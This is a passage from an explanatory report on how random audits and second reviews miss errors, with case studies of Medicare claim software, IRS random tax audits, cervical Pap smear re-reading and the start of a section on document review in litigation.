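| 1 in 200 | 1,050 | 63% | 1.6 quarters | 1,660 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 105 | 10% | 10.5 quarters | 1,100 |

The audit reviews one claim in 1,050, so on average it finds one of every 1,050 claims that the software pays wrongly. It finds a common error in the first quarter, while a rare one may last for years. In either case, the error has usually affected at least a thousand or so claims before the audit finds it. CERT reviews about one claim in 29,000, so a faulty setting in Medicare's software could affect some 29,000 claims, worth over $11 million at the average payment, for each one that reaches a CERT reviewer.

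Errors continue to accumulate while an audit is being finished. HealthSCOPE was still amending its response to the Nevada audit in May 2022, seven months after the quarter ended. In the case shown in the middle row of the table, the software would make another 2,450 errors in that time.

A full scan finds wrong claims much faster if it includes a rule that the test is free. A nightly scan would flag about the first 11 after one day. Even a quarterly scan would find all 1,050, so the administrator could refund every patient, not just those in a sample.

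A scan can miss an error indefinitely if none of its rules covers it. Nevada's auditor scanned for preventive care that should have been free, and its categories included Covid vaccinations but apparently not office visits for Covid tests. The random sample caught the error with those visits because a reviewer compared the whole claim with the plan's terms. A scan will also repeat a mistake if the people who wrote it misread the plan in the same way as those who configured the payment software. Nevada's auditor reduced that risk by setting its own rules from the plan document, although this led to disputes such as the one over spinal treatment.

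Administrators can also check for sudden changes. If the share of patients paying for a test jumps from zero to 100% overnight, staff can see the change without knowing what the plan covers. This would catch a bad update quickly, but would miss a setting that was wrong from the first day.

Someone also needs to know what all the payment edits are. Medicare's contractors can write their own, and GAO found in an earlier report, GAO-13-102, that the reports CMS reviewed were not designed to give a comprehensive overview of them. CMS also tied little of the contractors' award fees, 3% or less, to using effective edits.

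A random sample and a scan work best in sequence. When the sample turns up a software error, the auditor can write a rule for it and search every claim for the same error. Claim Technologies Incorporated marked each error as manual or system, so the plan can see where such a search is worthwhile, but it did not report how many other patients had paid for the same laboratory test or Covid visit. Its main recommendation from the random sample was for HealthSCOPE to coach its examiners to avoid manual errors. The sample contained three manual errors, none of which changed a payment. The two errors that did change a payment came from system settings, which coaching examiners would not correct.

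## Random tax audits and the evasion they do not find

Tax examiners can miss income that leaves no trace on a return, just as reviewers can miss a false health claim backed by convincing fake records. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of returns for decades, and researchers have compared what its examiners found with evidence from other sources.

### A score, and a sample that ignores it

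The IRS can audit only a small share of returns. It chooses many of them with a formula called the Discriminant Function System (DIF), which scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed by a significant amount. A high score makes an audit more likely. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the formula as a modified linear discriminant analysis, a method that weights the items on a return to separate two groups as well as possible. As at U.S. Bank, staffing limits how many cases are reviewed, and nearly all returns go unflagged.

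The IRS calls audits of suspicious returns operational audits, and it does not use their results to fit DIF. If it did, the formula would mainly reflect the kinds of evasion it already flags. A bank's model has the same problem if it is trained only on the suspicious cases the bank has detected.

The National Research Program (NRP) avoids this by choosing returns at random, whatever their score. The IRS sorts taxpayers into classes by income and the tax credits they claim, divides the classes into strata and draws a random sample from each. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pools the samples for tax years 2006 to 2013, which contain 105,167 taxpayers, or about 13,000 a year. The IRS oversamples high earners, so the top 1% by reported income make up 12,003 of the total, more than ten times their share of the population. National estimates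 use weights to correct for this.

NRP examiners check almost the whole return, while operational audits focus on particular issues. Examiners in the earlier Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program checked every line. The NRP is designed to produce similar results at a lower cost and with less trouble for taxpayers.

Henderson and colleagues put the sample at about 15,000 returns a year in 2022 and said it had been shrinking and was under pressure to shrink further. Part of its cost is the revenue examiners could have raised elsewhere. In a simulation described below, 5,400 random audits found $12.7 million in unpaid tax, while the same number of audits aimed at the most promising returns found $43.6 million. The difference is about $5,700 an audit, or $86 million a year for 15,000 audits. The real figure is probably higher, because the IRS can pick its targets from the whole country, while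 the simulated audits were chosen from only about 10,000 returns a year. Random audits also burden honest people, since 53% of those in the simulation found less than $200.

By 2026 the IRS had far fewer people for either kind of audit. Its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Treasury watchdog figures reported by the trade publication CFO Brew. New audits of individuals fell 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and audit revenue fell 35%. Random audits may be an easy target for further cuts because they bring in less money than other audits.

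### What the IRS does with the results

The IRS uses the sample to estimate part of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the gap for 2014 to 2016 at $496 billion a year, or 15% of the tax owed. The newest returns behind that figure were about seven years old when GAO published it, so growth in evasion can take years to appear in the estimate.

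The IRS also uses the sample to refit DIF. The sample includes returns the formula would have flagged and returns it would have passed over, so the IRS can see which features were associated with unpaid tax in both groups.

When an NRP examiner misses evasion, the mistake lowers the estimate of the tax gap, and the return enters the data for DIF as an example of an honest one.

### Evaders whom examiners had already audited

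Guyton and colleagues looked for evasion that random audits had missed among high earners. NRP examiners in 2006–2013 found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income. The rate was 4% to 5% across most of the income distribution but only 0.6% among the top 0.01%. The low rate at the top could mean that the richest Americans were unusually honest or that examiners missed some of their unreported income.

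Operational audits offer one way to test the random-audit estimates because, like any targeted sample, they set a minimum for total evasion. The IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended an average of $967 million in additional tax. Even if everyone it didn't audit paid in full, the group evaded 1.2% of the tax it owed. The NRP estimate for the same group was less than 0.05%.

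Wealthy taxpayers often dispute what auditors recommend, and those in the top 0.01% contest more than half of the money. Even if they were right about half of it, the minimum would still be 0.6%, at least 12 times the NRP figure. Sampling error could explain some of the difference because the group is small. But Guyton and colleagues argue that if the operational audits caught half of the group's evasion, the NRP estimate should have been twice the operational total, and sampling error almost certainly cannot explain so large a shortfall.

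The researchers had a more direct test for offshore accounts. The US government began cracking down on hidden foreign accounts in 2008, and tens of thousands of people came forward. They compiled one list of 50,020 participants in voluntary disclosure programs and another of 31,752 people who first reported accounts in tax havens between 2009 and 2011. The IRS had already audited some of these people at random.

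NRP examiners had checked the foreign-account reporting of 98 program participants before they came forward, and flagged fewer than five. They had also checked 41 people from the other list and again flagged fewer than five. If everyone in these groups was hiding an account at the time, the examiners detected at most about 4% of the cases in the first group and 10% in the second.

The true sensitivity may have been higher, because anyone an examiner caught would have had nothing left to disclose and would not appear on the lists. The researchers therefore also looked at the full random sample, where nearly 7% of the top 0.01% were on one of the two lists. NRP examiners had found undeclared accounts for a far smaller share.

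### Evasion inside a business

Partnerships and S corporations, a common form of private company in the United States, generally pay no corporate income tax. These *pass-through businesses* report their profits to their owners, who pay tax on them as personal income. If a business understates its profit, an examiner can compare the owner's return with the form from the business and find that they match. Finding the understatement requires auditing the business, which NRP examiners rarely did.

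Examiners found that sole proprietors, whose business records they did check, had left out 37% of their business income, compared with less than 5% for pass-through owners. But in a separate program for tax years 2003 and 2004, the IRS audited 4,515 S corporations at random and found that they had under-reported their net income by 19.5%.

This matters most for the highest earners, who receive almost half of their reported income through pass-through businesses, compared with less than 5% for the bottom 90%. Since the 1980s, pass-through income has grown from 11% to 36% of the income of the top 1%. The IRS last audited partnerships at random in 1982. If partnerships have become more evasive since then, the random audits would have shown little sign of it.

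Even audits of the businesses themselves seem to have missed some schemes. Among large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1%, examiners found only about 5% of income unreported. Yet high-income owners of large S corporations were the most likely to use "micro-captive" insurance, in which an owner deducts premiums paid to an offshore insurer they also own. The IRS identified the users by requiring them to disclose the arrangements, and an internal review judged most of the disclosed arrangements abusive.

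Guyton and colleagues suggest that concealment has a fixed cost. A scheme that costs $50,000 to set up would make no sense for someone evading $10,000 in tax but would be cheap for someone evading $1 million. Frequent audits of the rich make such a scheme more attractive to them, provided that examiners cannot uncover it. Examiners are then least likely to catch the largest evaders.

A single correction for reviewer sensitivity, like the one for the bank whose reviewers recognised 60% of suspicious payments, would not work here. Multiplying all detected evasion by the same number raises the total but leaves each group's share unchanged.

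### How much the random audits missed

In their main estimate of the missing income, Guyton and colleagues assumed that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007, hid 95% of it and earned a taxable return of 6%, which gives about $60 billion in unreported income. They also assumed that pass-through businesses left out 20% of their business income and smaller shares of their investment income, and that the missing amounts belonged to owners in proportion to the income they reported. That added about $130 billion. For the low estimate, they used the S corporation audit results without adjustment, and for the high one, they assumed more hidden wealth, higher returns and more evasion by businesses.

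| Estimate for 2006–2013 | Share of the top 1%'s income that went unreported | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 2.3% | 11.4% |
| Low | 5.6% | 20.7% |
| Main | 9.2% | 33.0% |
| High | 14.9% | 44.2% |

The IRS's own total for unreported income already includes a large correction for evasion that its examiners miss. The researchers' additions raise that total by only 11% to 29%, but most of the added income belongs to the top 1%. Later data support the offshore part of the main estimate. Reports required of foreign banks under a law in force since 2014 suggest that the top 0.01% held about 33% of Americans' wealth in havens, close to the 36% that the researchers had assumed. The pass-through part is harder to check, mainly because nobody knows how evasion varies among owners at the very top.

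Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) wrote that random audits underestimate evasion at the top of the income distribution. In the 2025 version of the paper, they limited the claim to random audits as the IRS conducted them for tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners with bank records and time to audit related businesses could find much more evasion in the same sample, so random selection does not itself cause the underestimate.

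### Using differences between examiners

The IRS has long known that its examiners miss some evasion, and it corrects for this with *detection-controlled estimation* (DCE), which relies on differences in how much examiners find.

Suppose three examiners each audit many similar returns. The first finds an average of $1,000 in unpaid tax per return, the second $600 and the third $500, so the overall average is $700. If the returns really are similar, the differences must come from the examiners. If the first examiner also finds everything, the true average is $1,000, and the IRS should multiply the total unpaid tax it found by about 1.4. The actual method uses a statistical model that also accounts for what is on each return, but it rests on the same two assumptions.

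Using the IRS's method of correcting for income that examiners miss, Guyton and colleagues estimate that people failed to report 10.7% of true income in 2008–2013. Examiners found 3.8%. The other 6.9%, nearly two-thirds of the estimated evasion, comes from the correction.

The assumption that the best examiners find everything fails for offshore accounts, which even skilled examiners almost never detected because they lacked the information. If each return in the example also had $400 hidden where none of the three examiners could see it, the true average would be $1,400, but the method would still give $1,000 because their results would be the same. Pass-through businesses pose a similar difficulty, since whether anyone audited the business seems to have depended mainly on IRS procedures and the type of business. DCE can therefore estimate only what a better examiner would have found with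 the same access.

The other assumption, that examiners receive comparable returns, may also fail, because a sensible manager gives the hardest cases to the best examiners. If the first examiner's returns contained more evasion, part of the $1,000 reflects the cases and not the examiner's skill, and the method overestimates what the other two missed. The two failures bias the estimated total in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel out, but this can't be relied on.

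DCE also provides little information about who evaded. One older method multiplied each person's detected evasion by a factor, so anyone with none detected got no correction. Other methods spread the missing income according to reported income or simulate it from the items on each return. The estimated evasion rate in the top 0.1% varies by about 10 percentage points depending on the method.

### The dispute over the top 1%

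Gerald Auten and David Splinter put the top 1%'s share of unreported income at about 18%, treat it as constant over time, and argue that audit data support this figure. Guyton and colleagues put the share between 21.9% and 39.4% by combining detection-controlled estimation (DCE) with their own additions. They suspect that Auten and Splinter's figure is lower because it omits offshore and pass-through evasion. An earlier study by Andrew Johns and Joel Slemrod, which used DCE on returns for 2001, put the share at 27%.

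Auten and Splinter criticized the original paper in a 2021 comment. Reck, Risch and Zucman, three of the paper's five authors, responded by restating their finding that random audits substantially under-measure evasion at the top. The comparison with known offshore evaders is strong evidence for that finding regardless of how the DCE correction is distributed. The size of the shortfall depends on such choices, though, and an estimate based on the same audits cannot settle it.

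The dispute matters less for measures of overall inequality. The top 1% received 20.3% of reported income in 2006–2013. When Guyton and colleagues add every type of unreported income, their estimates of that share range from 20.3% to 22.4%.

### Raising revenue and measuring evasion with the same audits

The IRS runs its random and operational audits separately. Henderson and colleagues, some of them IRS researchers, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

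The researchers used National Research Program (NRP) results for 2006 to 2014 as a test population for which the correct tax was already known. Each year, a program could select 600 returns from more than 10,000 and then estimated the average unpaid tax per return. It received its audit results a year late, as the IRS often does, and used them to improve its predictions. The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

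Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much an audit of each return would yield. It converts the predictions into risk scores and groups returns with similar scores. It then chooses a group at random, with riskier groups more likely to be chosen, and draws a return at random from that group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the program can weight the results to estimate the population average, as in the weighted bank samples described earlier. One setting controls how strongly the method favours risky returns.

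| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, the rest highest predictions | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

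Adaptive Bin Sampling found 93% as much money as the greediest method, and its estimate was right on average. However, the estimate had a standard deviation of 24.5%, so a 20% rise in evasion from one year to the next could easily go unnoticed.

The second method in the table estimates the average from a model's predictions. Its typical error, combining bias and standard deviation, is about 10%, so in any one year it was usually closer to the truth than Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues reject it because public agencies need unbiased estimates. A larger sample would also favour Adaptive Bin Sampling, because its standard deviation would fall to roughly 5% with 15,000 audits instead of 600, while more audits would not necessarily remove the model's bias.

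Merging the two programs would be harder in practice than in the simulation, where every audit was a thorough NRP examination. Operational audits look at fewer issues, so the IRS would have to make them more thorough or accept that they miss more.

Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its audit selection. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency had piloted a new AI method for selecting taxpayers to audit but had not documented its key components and technical specifications. The pilot may draw on this research. Without that documentation, an outsider would struggle to check that every return still has a known chance of selection, which an unbiased estimate requires.

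The simulation also counts any tax that NRP examiners missed as tax that nobody owed. One of the other methods, which favoured returns on which the model's predictions were uncertain, audited more high earners than the greedy method but found no more money. Henderson and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that NRP audits may measure high incomes inaccurately. If so, some of those extra audits may have selected people who owed more tax, which the simulation did not count because the original examiners had missed it.

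## Negative Pap smears: when the second reader misses the error too

Tax researchers had to use offshore disclosures and other outside evidence to estimate what examiners missed. In cervical screening, researchers have measured how often the person who checks a result overlooks the error. In one large trial, this happened almost three times in four.

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, spread on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to read these slides, searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. A pathologist checks the slides that look abnormal. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing wrong, the woman usually gets a negative result without a doctor looking at her slide.

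In most of this evidence, a person did the first reading rather than an automated screen. But the negative slides are still an unflagged pool, where an abnormality the first reader missed can go undetected for years. Re-reading them is much the same task as sampling unflagged payments at a bank.

### The 10% rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 493.1274 Standard* requires US laboratories to re-read at least 10% of the cases that their cytotechnologists judge negative. The second reader must be a technical supervisor (typically a pathologist), a cytology supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist. The eCFR's *§ 493.1469 Standard* defines that experience as at least three years of full-time work in the past ten. First readers should not know which of their slides a colleague will check.

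The laboratory chooses cases at random but has to include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, because their slides are more likely to contain missed abnormalities. *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collects older studies. At one state laboratory, re-reading found abnormal cells in 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears and in 1.5% of negative smears from high-risk patients.

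The second reader must finish before the laboratory reports the result, so if that reader finds an abnormality, the woman's first report includes it. Medicare's auditors, by contrast, examine claims after contractors have paid or denied them.

Including extra high-risk patients helps catch misses, but the laboratory must then weight the results before projecting them onto all its negatives, as the IRS does with the high earners it oversamples.

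Even a perfect second reader who re-read a random 10% of negatives would leave about 90% of the misses undetected. The 10% rule is still current, though, and New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of proposed revisions to the state's laboratory standards, keeps it. It also requires pathologists who act as first readers to have some way of verifying their negatives, such as exchanging slides with a colleague.

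### A trial of people and a machine as second readers

*The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) reports how well second readers performed on 25,124 analysed slides in a trial of Autopap, an automated slide reader. At the lowest threshold, which counts even mildly atypical cells of uncertain significance, people routinely re-reading slides missed 73% of the abnormal ones and found 11. Autopap, used as the second reader, missed 34% and found 80.

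Autopap found more abnormal slides than people did partly because it had more to find. The percentages imply that it had about 121 abnormal slides to catch and people had about 41. Miss rates are the fairer comparison, and Autopap's was still much lower. At the next threshold up, which requires a definite low-grade abnormality, people missed every abnormal slide and Autopap missed 58.8%, but there were few such slides.

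Manual re-reading lowered the laboratory's false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides it reported as negative, by less than 1%. This is about what one would expect, because people who re-read 10% of negatives and recognise 27% of the abnormal slides among them catch 2.7% of the misses. That would lower a false-negative rate of 20% to about 19.5%.

Renshaw and colleagues report a 5.7% reduction for Autopap in their results but a reduction of more than 25% in their conclusions. The two figures agree if the first is in percentage points and the second is relative to the original rate, which was below 25%.

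The second readers' miss rate was more than three times that of the first readers. One likely reason is that the first reader has already caught the easy cases, leaving slides whose abnormal cells are few or ambiguous. People who rarely find anything may also search less carefully. Either effect would also apply to investigators who re-check cases that software has passed.

A laboratory therefore can't use manual re-reading to measure how often its first readers err. Suppose it receives 10,000 smears, of which 500 are abnormal, and the first readers catch 400. The other 9,600 slides contain 100 misses. A second reader checks 960 of these slides, which include about ten misses, and recognises 27% of those misses, or 2.7 on average. The laboratory extrapolates to 27 misses across the 9,600 slides and reports recall of 94%, when the true figure is 80%.

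Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) report in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* that most US laboratories said they caught well over 95% of abnormal smears, based on re-reading, while large blinded studies consistently found a figure of around 80%.

### Dividing by what the reviewer recognises

If a laboratory knows its second readers' sensitivity, it can correct the result. Say that a share p of the negative slides is really abnormal and that the second reader recognises a share s of those. If a pathologist has removed any false alarms, the second reader's finds make up p × s of the slides re-read. Dividing by s gives the true elusion rate:

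p = observed rate / s

In the example, the second reader finds abnormal cells in 0.28% of the slides, and 0.28% divided by 0.27 is 1.04%, which is right.

Dividing the observed rate by the second reader's sensitivity overstates the elusion rate unless false alarms are removed first. Suppose the true elusion rate is 1%, and the second reader catches 27% of the missed abnormal slides but also calls 1% of normal slides abnormal. The observed rate is then 0.27% from real misses plus 0.99% from false alarms, or 1.26%. Dividing 1.26% by 0.27 gives 4.7%, almost five times the true rate.

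The limit must also be divided by the second reader's sensitivity when that reader finds no misses in the sample. By the rule of three, 300 clean slides would limit the elusion rate to about 1% if the second reader recognised every miss. At a sensitivity of 27%, the limit rises to about 3.7%.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Highest elusion rate after 300 clean slides | Clean slides needed for a limit of 1% |
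|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 27% | 3.7% | 1,110 |
| 14% | 7.1% | 2,140 |

The 27% sensitivity is itself an estimate. If it comes from 11 finds among about 41 abnormal slides, its 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 43%. The laboratory can allow for uncertainty in both the sensitivity and the observed rate by splitting the 5% risk of error between them. The 300 clean slides then limit the observed rate to 1.2%, and with a sensitivity as low as 14%, the elusion rate could be as high as 8.6%. If second readers might miss every abnormality, as with definite abnormalities in the Autopap trial, the sensitivity could be zero and a clean sample would set no upper limit on the elusion rate.

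Second readers' poor sensitivity also delays the discovery of drift. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls 10,000 slides negative each year and is wrong about 1% of them. Colleagues re-read 1,000 of these slides, which contain ten misses, and find 2.7 misses on average. If the cytotechnologist's misses double, they find 5.4. If the laboratory investigates anyone with six or more errors found in a year, it has a 45% chance of noticing the doubling after a full year, and about a 6% chance of wrongly singling out a reader with the usual number of misses. With perfect second readers and a similar rate of false alarms, the chance of noticing the doubling would be 84%.

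### Finding out how good the second reader is

Renshaw, Brimo and Auger argue that re-reading negative slides has no controls. Because nobody knows which slides are abnormal, a laboratory can't tell how many the second reader missed. They recommend *rapid prescreening* instead, in which someone looks quickly at every slide before the full reading, while the abnormal slides are still in the set.

Suppose 500 of a laboratory's slides are abnormal and the quick look picks out 200 of them. A different person then reads every slide in full, without knowing the result of the quick look, and misses 40 of the 200. The full reader's miss rate is therefore about 20%. The quick look can miss many abnormal slides, because it is used only to find some on which to test the full reader.

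This works if the two readers' errors are unrelated. If the slides that the full reader misses are also harder to spot at a glance, the estimated miss rate will be too low. Suppose the full reader misses 100 of 500 abnormal slides, a true miss rate of 20%. If the quick look picks out 40% of the slides the full reader catches but only 20% of those the full reader misses, it finds 160 of the first group and 20 of the second. The estimated miss rate is then 20 out of 180, or 11%.

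At McGill University's hospital laboratory in Montreal, up to 15 cytotechnologists gave 51,792 smears a quick look over 16 months, usually taking 45 to 90 seconds a slide. Pathologists settled the disagreements. The laboratory's estimated sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, but these averages don't show the spread among individual readers, which ran from 64% to 100%. Some readers saw only a few hundred slides, so the extremes may be partly chance.

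Renshaw and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the share of slides that each reader calls abnormal. When the laboratory's sensitivity was 85%, readers who flagged fewer slides tended to miss more (a correlation of 0.83). At 88% the correlation was 0.28, and in a group of readers chosen to have an overall sensitivity of 95% there was no correlation. Counting flagged slides may identify a poor reader in a weak laboratory, but it is unlikely to show when a good reader is starting to decline.

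*Rapid review* is a quick second look at every negative slide. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, traces its use in Wales, where guidance called for 60 seconds a slide. Experts preferred it to re-reading 10% of negative slides at normal speed because studies had found it at least as good at preventing false negatives. By 1999, every laboratory in Wales and 96% of those in England used it.

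Rapid review of every negative slide should catch more misses than re-reading one in ten at normal speed. The US limit of 100 slides in an eight-hour day allows nearly five minutes for each, so the 10% check takes about half a minute when averaged over all negative slides. Rapid review takes about a minute per slide, twice that average, but covers ten times as many slides. If second readers at normal speed recognise 27% of the misses they see, the 10% check catches 2.7% of all misses. Rapid reviewers who recognised only 10% would catch almost four times as many.

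Rapid review does not show how many errors the second reader also misses. Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, examined 20 measures from European cervical and bowel cancer screening and found none that every program used. They consider rapid review a reasonable early warning about individual readers if the laboratory certifies its reviewers. But it only compares one person's opinion with another's, without a tissue sample to confirm either.

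At least two Welsh laboratories tested their rapid reviewers by planting slides with known abnormalities among those to be reviewed. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted slides, sensitivity on slides of that kind is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. A laboratory can run this test without waiting for anyone to fall ill. A bank could do the same by mixing old cases that led to a suspicious activity report into a sample of unflagged payments.

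Planted slides with textbook abnormalities, or planted payments that the old rules caught easily, would make reviewers look better than they are. The best cases to plant are ones that a first reader or screen passed and that later evidence showed to be abnormal. Reviewers must not recognise the planted cases, and the laboratory has to rotate them before anyone memorises them. Castanon reports that the Welsh laboratories used planted slides to test rapid review but gives no results.

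### A better second reader can make the first look worse

In late 2021, new managers at the Southern Health and Social Care Trust in Northern Ireland noticed that some of its cervical screeners seemed to be missing too many abnormal slides. *Summary Report on Issues Related to Northern Ireland Cervical Screening Programme (NICSP)* (Atherton, 2026) reviewed the investigations that followed. The Royal College of Pathologists' consultants concluded that a significant number of women had probably received negative results for slides that other British laboratories would have reported as abnormal.

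Part of the apparent problem may have come from how the trust's laboratory measured sensitivity. British laboratories usually calculate a first reader's sensitivity by counting the misses that rapid review finds. The trust's laboratory instead gave its slides a second full reading, which ought to find more misses and so make the first reader's sensitivity look lower. Suppose a first reader catches 90 of 100 high-grade abnormalities. If a rapid reviewer finds three of the other ten, the first reader's sensitivity is calculated as 97% (90 of 93). If a second full reading finds six, it is calculated as 94% (90 of 96), just under the 95% that British laboratories expect.

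Atherton found that laboratories and official guidance still disagreed about which comparison to use. The trust had set its own lower targets. Quality assurance visits had raised the data problem in 2009 and concerns about staff performance in 2014, but nobody followed these up properly. The laboratory's rate of high-grade results fell from 1.6% in 2012/13 to 0.51% in 2021/22 without explanation.

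The trust then ran a look-back. Staff at other laboratories re-read the last negative slide, where available, of 17,425 women whose slides had first been read by one of four screeners under suspicion. Women without a usable slide were offered a new test. Wilson and Brown (2025), in *Independent expert opinion on findings of the Cervical Screening Review*, count six missed high-grade abnormalities, or 0.04% of the slides, and low-grade abnormalities in another 2.07%. The look-back found no missed cancers.

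Wilson infers that the first readers' sensitivity for high-grade abnormalities was 99.96%. But that figure is one minus the elusion rate, not sensitivity (recall), which depends on how many high-grade slides the readers caught. At the laboratory's rates of 0.51% to 1.6%, they would have caught some 80 to 260 in about 16,000 smears. With six misses, recall would be roughly 93% to 98%. If the re-readers recognised only half the misses, it would be roughly 87% to 96%. These estimates are crude. They may also be too high, because the look-back covered only each woman's last slide and excluded women who already had cancer.

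A disaster still looks unlikely after the look-back. Re-readers who know a laboratory is under suspicion tend to report too many abnormalities, yet those in this look-back found fewer high-grade misses than Wilson expected. Atherton concludes that large numbers of women probably were not harmed, but that nobody can say how much of the original alarm came from how the laboratory calculated sensitivity.

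### Working back from later cancers

A cancer diagnosis can reveal an error that every reader missed. When a patient has a high-grade abnormality or cancer, US laboratories must review all her available negative smears from the previous five years and tell her doctor if they find a serious discrepancy that affects her current care. At the state laboratory in the CDC table, 13.6% of the negative smears reviewed this way turned out to be abnormal, compared with 0.7% in the random sample.

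The 13.6% comes from a targeted sample, so it can't be applied to negative smears in general, but the sample does include the misses that matter most. In Poland, 613 of about three million smears taken in 2010–2013 were negative but came from women diagnosed with cancer within 42 months. A random audit would have to review nearly 5,000 negative slides, on average, to find one of them.

In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) linked screening records to the national cancer register to find negative smears from women later diagnosed with cancer. Another 1,306 women had received an abnormal result before their diagnosis, so screening had flagged about 68% of the women with cancer. Three pathologists with 30 years' experience independently re-read 374 of the negative slides, mixed with others chosen at random. At least two of the three called 204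 of the 374 (54.6%) abnormal.

The same pathologists also reported abnormalities in 23.9% of the random slides first read as normal. Some of these may have been real misses, but others may have been false alarms, because the experts knew the purpose of the study and often disagreed with one another. If all of the 23.9% were false alarms and the experts overlooked nothing, about 40% of the slides that preceded cancer were misread, rather than 54.6%, since 40% plus 23.9% of the remaining 60% is roughly 54.6%.

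Some of the other slides probably contained no abnormal cells for a second reader to find. The person taking the smear may have missed the affected area, or the cancer may have developed later.

Tracing cancers is also slow. In 2019–2021, the Polish experts re-read slides that were six to eleven years old. There are also few cancers to trace. The Southern Health and Social Care Trust (2025) puts cervical cancer diagnoses in its area at about 15 a year. Suppose that, on average, five of them follow a recent negative smear, and the trust raises an alarm when a year's count reaches ten. If misses doubled that average, the chance of an alarm in any one year would be only 54%, and the trust would already have waited years for the cancers to appear.

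Individual cases can also be hard to interpret. According to the BBC's *Eight women developed cancer after smear test misread, says report*, the trust checked the records of 207 women with cancer and found eight whose slides had been misread. It said nobody could conclude that the misreadings had led to the cancers, although correct readings could have meant earlier treatment.

Some programs instead use the next screening round to look for precancerous abnormalities, which are far more common than cancers and appear sooner. Lei and colleagues warn that this can reward poor laboratories. A laboratory that misses the same abnormality again at the next round records no error, so its estimated sensitivity goes up.

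### When a virus test comes first

Many programs now test first for human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection that causes cervical cancer, and read a smear only if the test is positive. Wales switched in September 2018. By 2018/19, smears made up 37.5% of its screening tests, and its last four smear laboratories had merged into one. Northern Ireland has also switched and now reads its smears at a single site in Belfast.

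Most unflagged women in these programs had a negative HPV test and usually have no slide for a second reader to check. A laboratory could retest a random sample of the stored material with another manufacturer's test. That might reveal a faulty test or a handling error, but not a poor sample. Lei and colleagues cite Dutch evidence that sensitivity varied between brands of test and between self-collected and clinician-collected samples.

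Smears still matter for women with a positive test, because a misread slide can delay their treatment. Re-reading should find more missed abnormalities per slide in this group, since abnormalities are more common. But there are fewer slides, so a decline in one reader's accuracy may take longer to detect. As vaccinated women reach screening age, laboratories should also find fewer abnormalities, so a fall in that number could mean either less disease or more misses.

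Laboratories that run both Pap and HPV tests on the same women can use a positive HPV result to choose which negative smears to re-read. The HPV result does not depend on anyone spotting abnormal cells by eye. In *Rescreening Practices of Negative Papanicolaou Tests With Positive Human Papillomavirus Test Result*, Goyal, Davey and colleagues surveyed laboratories in a 2019 education program of the College of American Pathologists. Of the 667 that replied, 59.4% did not use HPV results this way.

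When software reads the slides, a laboratory's problem is closer to that of the banks. In October 2012, Wales introduced a computer system that analysed images of smears. According to Castanon, staff had to check only about 20% of the slides it classed as negative before the laboratory issued a result. To estimate how many abnormal slides were among the other 80%, a laboratory would have to sample those too.

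US rules leave some doubt about whether the 10% re-reading requirement covers slides that a device clears alone. The requirement refers to cases that qualified people have interpreted as negative. For automated and semi-automated devices, including newer ones that use AI, the Code of Federal Regulations requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions and any other applicable requirements, but it does not specify a 10% check of slides the device clears alone. New York's standards call for closer supervision of people who use semi-automated devices, with a review of each person's workload limit every three months in the first year instead of every six. That review includes the results of re-reading 10% of the person's negatives.

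Some semi-automated devices choose which parts of a slide a person examines. A second reader who looks only at those parts will also miss any abnormal cells outside them, so at least some of the re-reading has to cover the whole slide.

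## Documents a search left behind: the elusion test in litigation

In a lawsuit, the lawyers who look for missed documents work for a client who may be better off if nobody finds them, whereas a cervical-screening laboratory gains nothing when a second reader overlooks an abnormal slide.

In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company that receives such a demand collects emails and files from the employees involved, picks out the relevant ones, holds back confidential exchanges with its lawyers and hands over the rest. This is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700. Companies therefore use an automated screen, which may be a list of keywords or *technology-assisted review* (TAR), software that learns from lawyers' decisions about some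 documents and ranks the others. Lawyers read what the screen selects, and the opponent sees only what they hand over.

Lawyers can badly misjudge how much a search has found. In a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found about 20%, as Grossman and Cormack recount in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020). Most of the documents they retrieved (79%) were relevant, which may have encouraged them to think the search was going well.

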